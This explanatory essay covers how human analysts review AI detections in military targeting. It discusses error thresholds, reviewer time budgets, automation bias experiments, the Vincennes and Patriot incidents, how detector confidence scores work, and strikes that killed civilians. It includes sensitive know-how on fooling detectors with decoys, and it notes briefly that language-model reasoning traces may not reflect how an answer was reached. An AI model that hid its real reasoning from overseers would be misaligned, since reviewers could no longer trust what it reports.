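best threshold = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [(value of a correct dismissal − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

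At a base rate of 1 per cent, the first part equals 99. The original threshold lies midway between the two curves, where the evidence is equally likely to come from either kind of vehicle, so under the formula it is the best choice only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable when a false alarm takes up three minutes of an analyst's time, but it is plainly unreasonable when a false alarm leads to a strike on a truck full of farm workers. A force should therefore accept much weaker evidence for showing a vehicle to an analyst than for attacking it. It should also ask who chose the threshold, because a system's designers may weigh the two errors differently from its users, as Douer and Meyer point out.

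Reviewing only the flagged vehicles cannot reveal targets that the detector missed. In the original example, five launchers are among the 9,410 vehicles that the detector did not flag, and an analyst could review all 590 flags perfectly without finding them. Checking a random sample of the unflagged vehicles could reveal some, but this is slow when misses are rare. A sample of 500 would take another 25 hours to check and, about three times in four, would contain no launchers. Testing the detector on images in which the launchers' locations are already known is quicker, provided that those images resemble the ones it will be used on.

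Human review also causes misses. A reviewer who passes 95 per cent of the true flags rejects about five of the 95 launchers that the detector found. A second reviewer with the same error rate, who looks only at what the first one passed, would reject four or five more. Adding reviewers in this way reduces false alarms but increases misses.

### How much the human adds

Signal detection theory also covers a person who decides with a machine's help. It treats the two as separate detectors, each with its own sensitivity, and shows how the person should combine the two judgments. A person who uses the machine well needs less evidence to conclude that a launcher is present when the machine has flagged one, and more when it has not.

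Douer and Meyer tested how closely people follow this model. In their first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective while a red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. The researchers varied how well each student could tell the items apart and how good the system was.

They then measured the human's share of the decision as the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the system's verdict is known. It is 0 per cent for someone who always follows the system's verdict, and 100 per cent for someone whose choices are unrelated to it. A high score does not prove skill, because someone who decided by tossing a coin would also score 100 per cent.

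The ideal share ranged from 12 per cent, for a weak judge with a strong system, to 87 per cent, for a strong judge with a weak system. The students' actual shares ranged from 46 to 85 per cent and were close to the ideal in most conditions, but the weak judges with the strong system took 46 per cent instead of the ideal 12. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. When the student and the system each had a sensitivity of 2.3, the pair reached 2.6, short of the 3.0 that was possible.

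In targeting, this means a human reviewer can make a good detector's results worse. To help, the reviewer needs to be reasonably skilled at the particular judgement and have some information of their own. Douer and Meyer repeat an example in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every shot but contributes nothing to the choice of target, because the light is their only information.

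The threshold also changes how much is left for the human to decide. In a second experiment, 30 students with weak judgement used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones but had different thresholds. The system with the looser threshold caught 99.6 per cent of defective items instead of 87 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 65 per cent instead of 13. Because 40 per cent of all items were defective, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 82 to 51 per cent. The students' share of the decision rose from 43 to 85 per cent. They were right to rely less on alarms that were wrong about half the time, but doing so left more of the decision to people who were bad at the task.

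The judgements were simple and came with immediate feedback, which analysts rarely get in war. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much an officer contributed to a particular strike.

### The time budget

The number of flags becomes a staffing problem once a force compares it with the time its reviewers have:

minutes per check = reviewer minutes available ÷ (items × checks per item)

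Suppose two analysts can each spend six hours of a shift looking at images. That gives them 720 minutes for 590 flags, or about 73 seconds per flag. If the rules require two separate checks of every flag, each check gets about 37 seconds. The strict threshold produces only 151 flags, which allows almost two and a half minutes per check, but the force misses 20 launchers instead of five. If a proper check takes three minutes, neither threshold leaves enough time for two checks of every flag. The force then has to find more analysts, accept a longer delay, examine fewer vehicles or drop one of the checks, and it is better to make that choice openly than to let the analysts rush.

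The result is an average, but flags often arrive in bursts. A fast detector can deliver all the flags for a region at once, so a staff with enough hours over the week may still not have enough on the morning a burst arrives.

How long a sound check takes depends on verification complexity, which is how hard it is to establish that the automation is working correctly. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, take the idea from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when checking it is harder. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 newer studies and found support for the importance of verification complexity. In one of them, on choosing job candidates, people spent less time examining the first levels of a display when it combined everything into a single matching score than when it gave separate scores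 for education, skills and personality. The quality of their decisions did not differ significantly. A single threat score for the workshop could also lead an analyst to spend less time examining the display, since it hides the parts the analyst would need to check.

The number of possible comparisons can grow much faster than the number of items. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients and could check each drug in a reference work. Simple cases had three medicines and three extra facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex cases had eight medicines and nine facts. Comparing every medicine with every fact would take nine comparisons in a simple case and 72 in a complex one. Yet the median time only about doubled, from 2 minutes 45 seconds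 to 5 minutes 25 seconds. Among students who opened the reference, the share of time spent reading it fell from about 34 to 20 per cent.

A target folder has the same structure. An analyst who checks five reports about the workshop may also need to check whether they agree on the date, the address and the owner, and whether two of them come from the same informant. A plan that allows a fixed number of minutes per report will allow too little time for the folders with the most reports.

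The time budget can show that people had too little time for a proper check, but having enough time doesn't guarantee that they checked properly. When the software in the medical experiment raised a false alarm about a safe drug, 45.9 per cent of the students who opened the relevant reference entry still acted on the alarm, although the entry contradicted it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat each error rate as known and fixed. A force in the field may not know its detector's error rates or the base rate. Rates measured in tests may not hold for other vehicles, places or weather, and an enemy who learns that a detector is in use has reason to change how launchers look. Small differences in these rates can substantially change the results. If the example's false-alarm rate is 10 per cent instead of 5, the number of flags rises to 1,085, the share that are correct falls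 to 9 per cent, and the review takes 54 hours. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent but there are only 50 launchers, the share of correct flags also falls to about 9 per cent. Planners should calculate the workload for a range of rates and assign enough staff for the worst case in that range.

Reviewers' speed and accuracy also vary. Three minutes may be more than enough to check a launcher in an empty desert but far too little to check one in a truck park.

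A reviewer who removes 90 per cent of false flags when launchers are common may remove a smaller share when launchers are rare. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding that automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, is particularly pronounced when the medical condition is rare or time is short.

The calculation is most useful for outputs like "launcher", where someone can eventually learn the right answer and count the errors. A force can estimate the positive predictive value of the label "rocket workshop" only if it finds out what was inside enough of the buildings that the system flagged. A force can still use the time budget for proposed plans, since it knows how many arrive and how many people can read them, but it can't calculate an error rate because a plan has no single right answer.

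## How well people check machine advice

How well people check a machine's advice depends on how busy and tired they are and how often the machine has been wrong before. Besides automation bias, they can show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than their own judgement.

### Overload, boredom and misplaced trust

People can hold only about four items in working memory when they can't rehearse them. Beyond that limit, their thinking breaks down rather than just slowing. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) apply this research to sailors who monitor cyber alerts on submarines. They add that acute stress narrows attention, so a sailor absorbed in one danger may not notice a real alert elsewhere on the display. An officer who compares five reports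 on the workshop with a map, a strike time and a no-strike list has more than four items to keep in mind.

Frequent false alerts also lead people to expect that the next one will be false, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Cyber-defence teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 per cent of them, and report that 83 per cent are false, according to figures from the security company Vectra AI cited by Conklin and colleagues. In hospitals, between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms are invalid, and staff respond measurably more slowly to real emergencies as a result. Ignoring a type of alert that has nearly always been harmless is a reasonable way to save time, but people who do so may miss a real one. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a crew's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, but they have not yet tested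 whether those data predict how well people review alerts.

Long monitoring causes trouble because almost nothing happens. Naval personnel searching sonar images of the seabed may go through a whole set without finding a threat. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people give up a search sooner when targets are rare, and that finding one target can make them stop looking for others. Software that marks suspicious objects can make this worse if the operator assumes it has marked everything worth seeing.

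Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts the label "rocket tubes" for a load of drainpipes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when nobody looks for a family behind the workshop because the software marked no people there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's review, which also found that people make significantly more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to study the next one. Users of a more accurate detector may therefore be less likely to catch each mistake it makes, even though it makes fewer.

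Frequent mistakes can make people trust a machine too little. Smith and colleagues describe a simulated drone task in which people complied less with alerts from a system that often raised false alarms. In another experiment, users lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. This form of algorithm aversion is harmful because people need the most help with the hard targets.

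### The West Point experiment

The best direct comparison of soldiers and civilians builds on *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge from the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. Of these ten, the first five were easier, and in the last five one of the three features could be completely hidden.

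After most answers, the researchers gave participants advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers also told them that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and randomised whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people in the middle and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most knowledge and experience. They conclude that novices are somewhat averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable are better balanced.

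But the study's measure counts every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who is misled by it.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias and aversion, they used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

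| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled chance of this when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did (3.9 against 9.0 per cent). Both figures make people look more careful than they were, because they appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Each person had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions, so 236 cadets should produce about 524 rounds with AI advice and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The reported totals are close to these numbers.

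In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve, and members of the public more than one time in six. These modelled rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times, and the 229 cases of "aversion" would be almost nine in ten of those. Cadets who had scored 77 per cent in practice cannot plausibly have started with the wrong answer that often and rejected the correct advice each time. The count almost certainly includes many cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

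Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers. They still conclude that both cadets and civilians were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Their numbers do not support this conclusion or show that the two groups are equally averse to AI.

The gap in automation bias between the cadets and the public may be wider than the published rates suggest. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could only change an answer that was right to begin with. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, since the public scored only 52 per cent during practice. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as they did during practice, the cadets gave up about 10 per cent of their right answers after wrong AI advice, and the public about 35 per cent. But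 many of the public's right answers must have been lucky guesses, which are easy to give up, so the cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at recognising aircraft.

West Point's teaching about AI is another possible reason. Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives it little support, because a person's background in AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. They concede that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI partly reflects the later date.

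Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, even though that adviser was no more accurate than the other one in the experiment. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed confidence. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but an armed force whose officers respond to such descriptions has to make sure that they are true.

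The experiment did not test for errors of omission, because nobody could change an answer without first receiving advice. It also provides little evidence about tired or frightened people, since the cadets were answering a survey that took them a median of 12 minutes.

### Trained personnel with target-recognition aids

Smith and colleagues came closer to real working conditions. They analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar images from practice missions, into which the researchers had inserted realistic targets. In some sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the participants had to accept or reject each one. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that matched a system already in service.

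The software's circles did not help people find more targets. Rested participants found 79.4 per cent with the software and 78.7 per cent without it. Depending on the session, they accepted between 21 and 27 per cent of the false circles they saw and rejected between 17 and 22 per cent of the correct ones. The same people therefore trusted the software too much on some objects and too little on others. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would have reduced one error but risked increasing the other.

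At these rates, a reviewer in the search for rocket launchers would reject a fifth of the detector's 95 correct flags and accept a quarter of its 495 false ones, passing 76 launchers and about 124 other vehicles. Only 38 per cent of the approved list would be launchers, compared with 65 per cent for the more accurate reviewer described earlier. Because the rates come from sonar images rather than drone video, a force would need to measure its own analysts' rates, but it should not assume that training alone will bring them near those of the more accurate reviewer.

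The participants stayed awake for a full day and night and did their last session at seven the next morning. They still found 78.3 per cent of the targets, and took 73 minutes on average instead of 103. This does not show that the software protected them from fatigue, because no one did the task without it while tired, and the tired sessions always came last, when the participants had had the most practice.

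They did get worse at judging when they were wrong. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and their average rating for false alarms rose from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 after the night awake. The Navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat. A commander who saw only the detections and ratings would not be able to tell that the ratings had become less reliable.

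*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified figures as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's random opinion. Following it reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. They were more willing to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. The simulations cannot establish that people would do the same in combat, where mistaking an enemy for a civilian could get them killed.

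Some aids direct attention without giving an answer. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested a display that used eye tracking to draw a drone commander's attention to information that needed it, and participants performed better in simulated missions. Most of them were students with military training, and the performance measure, though common in military evaluations, has not been properly validated as a measure of human performance. The display's visual prompts also don't help a commander who is looking away from that part of the screen.

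### Whether explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help operators judge when to trust a system. Romeo and Conti's review, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that is too simple gives the operator a reason to agree but no way to test the claim, while one that is too demanding uses up the attention needed to test it.

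Language models make the second problem worse because they can produce pages of reasoning for every output. Conklin and colleagues note that these reasoning traces arrive faster than anyone can read them, and cite research showing that the traces often do not match how the model reached its answer. An officer may therefore read a whole trace without learning what produced the decision. They also cite one long-term study of security analysts using a language model in live work. The analysts used it to make sense of events and gather context, not to make final judgements. The study advises showing analysts evidence rather than recommendations.

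Knowing when a system fails is probably more useful than reading an argument for a particular answer. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested 98 students who used a simulated periscope to tell warships from merchant ships and judge their heading. The software's advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Its overall accuracy was 50 per cent, but knowing that figure would not have helped a student decide what to do with any particular image. A student who knew the effect of the weather could follow the advice on clear days and ignore it in fog. As the title indicates, meaningful communication helped the students adjust their trust, while superficially human features did not. An analyst looking at the workshop's yard would likewise gain more from knowing that the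 detector confuses drainpipes with rocket tubes at dusk than from a paragraph on why this load looks like rockets.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a Royal Air Force Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice favoured the automatic settings, which made it easier for the machine's error to set off a series of human and technical failures.

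This is the usual example of people accepting a machine's mistake, but the crews were not necessarily careless. If an organisation teaches its crews to rely on the automatic setting, a crew that does so is following its training. Kahn and colleagues likewise write that procedures which demand too much trust are a failure of senior decision-makers, not of the individual operator.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself and can add to that person's load. In Kahn's example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The example is sound, but the Navy can know that the computer flies the launch better because the conditions are well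 understood. A missile crew facing an unfamiliar object on its radar has much less reason for such confidence.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator gave the contact its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy".

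Aegis did have accurate data. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. They also show it transmitting only the code 6760 in Mode III, a kind of identification signal that civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can send Mode III signals too, so the code did not prove the aircraft was an airliner, but together with the climb it was good evidence against an attack.

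The crew came to believe that the contact was an Iranian F-14 fighter because of a different signal. An operator briefly saw a military code, Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. It was probably a real signal from another aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the area his equipment received signals from did not move with it unless he changed it by hand. That area was probably still around the airport the airliner had left, where military aircraft were also based. The operator announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

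The captain, Will Rogers, was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Before then, an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

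In the last half-minute or so before the decision, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer responsible for advising Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console, but passed on the report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. Rogers could not have seen the mistake on the large screen, because it could not show altitude.

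Naval medical officers suggested that stress had led the operator to fit what he saw to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The investigating officer concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

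Accounts also differ on where the report of a descent came from. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, says the report was true of a different aircraft. In this account, the airliner first carried the track number 4474, which the computer later gave to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got described the jet. US Department of Defense investigators found no such mix-up on the data link between the ships. They suggested that the operator had confused altitude with range, or that he had read out only the range and others had taken it for the altitude. If Cox is right, the computer's reuse of track numbers helped cause the error, and the crew did not simply misread good data.

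The Patriot accidents suggest that crews should question the machine more. Recordings from the Vincennes suggest that its crew should have consulted the machine more, but neither lesson would have been enough there, because the crew trusted one electronic reading, the military code, too much and another, the altitude, too little. They needed to ask whether the code belonged to the aircraft they were about to shoot down.

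The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides watched the contact climb and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information.

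## Checking what AI detects and classifies in images and sensor data

The crew of the Vincennes had only a radar track and a code to judge by. An analyst reviewing a detector's output usually also has a picture, which makes many wrong labels easy to catch. But software has already added a box, a label and a score to the picture, and the analyst needs to know how it produces them.

### From pixels to a labelled box

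A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Detection software passes the grid through a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings developers have adjusted using hand-labelled images. The early steps respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, and later steps combine these into larger shapes such as wheels or tubes. The network then proposes many rectangles that may contain an object and calculates a raw score in each rectangle for every class on its list. The software discards rectangles with low scores, keeps one where several overlap, and draws the remaining rectangles on the screen.

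A simple radar detector flags a spot when its echo is much stronger than those around it. Some radars build an image from the echoes, and a neural network can search that image as it would a photograph. Metal corners look bright in these images and smooth roads look black, so checking them takes an analyst trained to read radar.

Many detectors analyze each video frame separately. When the first Maven algorithms reached American forces in Somalia in 2017, they detected an object in some frames and missed it in others, so the markings flickered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the flickering distracted the analysts, who also thought the software marked too much and soon stopped using it.

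### What the score means

To get a score, the software converts the raw numbers into shares that add up to one. A common formula is:

score for a class = e^(raw number for that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes

Suppose the raw numbers for an object in the workshop's yard are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". The formula gives "launcher" a score of 0.84, which the screen may show as 84 per cent. If developers halve all three raw numbers, the labels stay in the same order but the score for "launcher" falls to 0.63. The formula does not make either score match how often such labels are right.

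Developers make that connection through calibration. They run the detector on images for which they know the answers, group the boxes by score, and count how many in each group are right. If only 63 per cent of the boxes that scored about 0.84 are right, the detector is overconfident. Dividing every raw number by two would correct this box's score but not change the label.

Calibration holds only for conditions like those in the test. If developers calibrate a detector where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and an operator uses it where one in a hundred is, a score of 0.8 means the vehicle has about a 27 per cent probability of being a launcher. This is true even if the launchers and the other vehicles look exactly as they did in the test.

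The shares must add up to one even when the object belongs to none of the classes. Developers can add a class for "none of these", but it works best on the kinds of clutter that were in the training images. Early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

An operator who sees a detection scored "84 per cent" should ask how often detections with that score have been right, and in what terrain. If nobody knows, the operator can still use the score to decide which detections to look at first, but it should not go into a target folder as a probability.

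### Why military objects are hard

The objects are often tiny. An official interviewed by The Cipher Brief compared the task with face recognition at an airport, where the face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view. An object that analysts look for from space fills about 0.02 per cent of the view, and its owners may be trying to hide it. In an image of 100 million pixels, the object would fill a patch about 140 pixels square.

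Some objects appear in few training images, or in images that are too much alike. The encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven* puts Maven's training set at 4 million or more labelled images, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 images. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Even a large collection may contain few images of launchers from directly above.

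A detector that works well in one place can perform much worse in new terrain. Maven models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff collected new satellite images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, as Manson recalls in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Retraining is a good remedy when many real targets are visible, as they were in that column, but it is harder to do for a few launchers that stay hidden.

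An enemy can also use decoys to fool a detector. An inflatable launcher only has to reproduce the features the detector relies on, and the better it does so, the higher the detector's score is likely to be. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an object is not a decoy.

### How accurate people and machines are

Most public accuracy figures for Maven come from Manson's reporting and describe old software. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The first generation of models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that accuracy "can drop to below 30%" in desert terrain, but that figure may come from the same early models.

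The published accounts do not explain whether these figures are hit rates or the share of boxes that are right.

A detector searching open ground has no fixed number of objects to misidentify, so testers need a different unit for false alarms, such as the number per square kilometre or per hour of video. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000 incorrect detections, which would take 50 hours to check at three minutes each.

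Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the early rates are a bad guide to today's systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now describes Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but a planner cannot calculate a workload from that phrase. More useful figures could come from the agency's accreditation scheme, which MeriTalk describes as the agency's first attempt at common criteria for the accuracy and reliability of such models. In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit models to a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). A force would still have to check whether the test images resembled those from its own area of operations.

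People also miss many targets. The sonar specialists in the 2025 study by Smith and colleagues found about 79 per cent of them, with or without software. Manson also describes a drone strike that was about to go ahead when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the man. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. These cases show that a detector can outperform trained people on particular footage, but we can't use them to estimate average performance because people tend to retell the striking ones.

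### What to ask of each box

The order of the check saves time. An analyst need not ask who is using a launcher that turns out to be a shadow.

To check whether a detected object is really there, the analyst needs the original image with the software's box switched off, and the frames before and after it. A real vehicle casts a shadow that fits the position of the sun, and it should also appear on a second sensor, such as an infrared camera. A box that sits on a glint or the edge of a cloud is probably a false alarm. A box that flickers between frames is a reason to look again, but it is weak evidence that nothing is there, because software that treats each frame separately can also lose real objects.

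To check a label, the analyst should name the features that distinguish the object from its nearest look-alike, then calculate whether the image is sharp enough to show them. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a 12-metre launcher is 40 pixels long, but a pipe 15 centimetres across is only half a pixel wide. The analyst needs a sharper image to tell whether it is a drainpipe or a rocket tube. Other signs that a label may be wrong are that it changes from frame to frame, that a second label has almost the same score, or that the analyst agrees with it but cannot say which feature settled it.

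To tell real equipment from a decoy, an analyst should look for signs that are hard to fake together, such as engine heat, fresh tyre tracks, a crew at work and movement between satellite passes. A single sign proves little, because an enemy can put a heater in an inflatable launcher. The analyst should suspect a decoy if the object has sat in exactly the same place for three weeks with no tracks leading to it.

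The analyst next checks whether this is the same object as in the earlier frames. Tracking software links boxes by position, speed and appearance. It can swap two trucks as they pass each other, or lose one under trees and pick up another on the far side. To confirm a match, the analyst needs unbroken footage since the last firm identification, or a distinguishing mark visible before and after the gap. A jump in position, a new track number or a sudden change in the object's length suggests a swap.

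A lost track matters more where civilian vessels or vehicles could be present. On small naval drones, spray on the lens sometimes stopped the algorithm from following a vessel. Manson told Bateman of an argument that forces could accept this where all civilian shipping had left the area, because knowing that a ship was there might be enough. On a road outside a town, if the algorithm loses a truck under trees, the truck that emerges could belong to anyone, including a civilian.

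A correct label does not show that the enemy is using the object now. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part software played in the strike, a detector that labelled the place "building" would have been right both before and after the wall went up. The analyst needs recent evidence of who goes in and what they do there. A change on the ground, such as a new wall or a separate gate, is a warning sign if it is more recent than the latest evidence of military use.

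The analyst must also check what else is in view, using the whole frame without the AI's detection boxes and enough footage to show people who walk in and out of it. The check has failed if nobody can say who last looked at the area outside the box.

### What the boxes leave out

A detection box draws attention to one part of the image, which helps if the object inside it matters most. An analyst with hundreds of boxes to clear will spend less time on the areas outside them. An area without a box may be empty, or it may hold something that scored just below the threshold or is not on the detector's list of classes, and these cases look the same on the screen.

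The classes a system can detect depend on what developers chose to label. If they labelled launchers and tanks but not tents, the system may never draw a box around a family camping behind the workshop, however sharp the image. Devitt warns that when engineers spend most of their time categorising military targets and little on protected objects, the resulting systems will not prioritise detecting civilians. Maven's display can outline no-strike zones in blue, alongside yellow boxes for potential targets. The blue outlines protect a clinic on the no-strike list, but not patients waiting in the road outside.

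The mark that shows a detection on an image can hide evidence. Maven's staff had to choose between an open box, which leaves the person inside it visible, and a solid blob, which might cover whatever the person has on their shoulder. If it does, an analyst cannot tell whether the object is a rifle or a shovel.

One safeguard is for analysts to search the plain image and note any people and protected objects before they switch on the detector's boxes. This uses up some of the time the software saves. To test whether it is worth the time, a force can add unmarked people to recorded footage and compare how often analysts notice them with the boxes on and off. Training the detector to mark civilians also helps, although analysts may then overlook the civilians it misses.

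Some people cannot be seen because they are inside a vehicle. On 1 April 2018 in Somalia, an American airstrike killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam after they accepted a ride from some men (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Reports of the strike do not describe any role for AI, but an analyst would have learned nothing about the passengers from a correct "vehicle" label.

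### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the house in Barisha, Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed while most surveillance was focused on the compound. The ground commander then called in an attack.

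Two men in the vehicle, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

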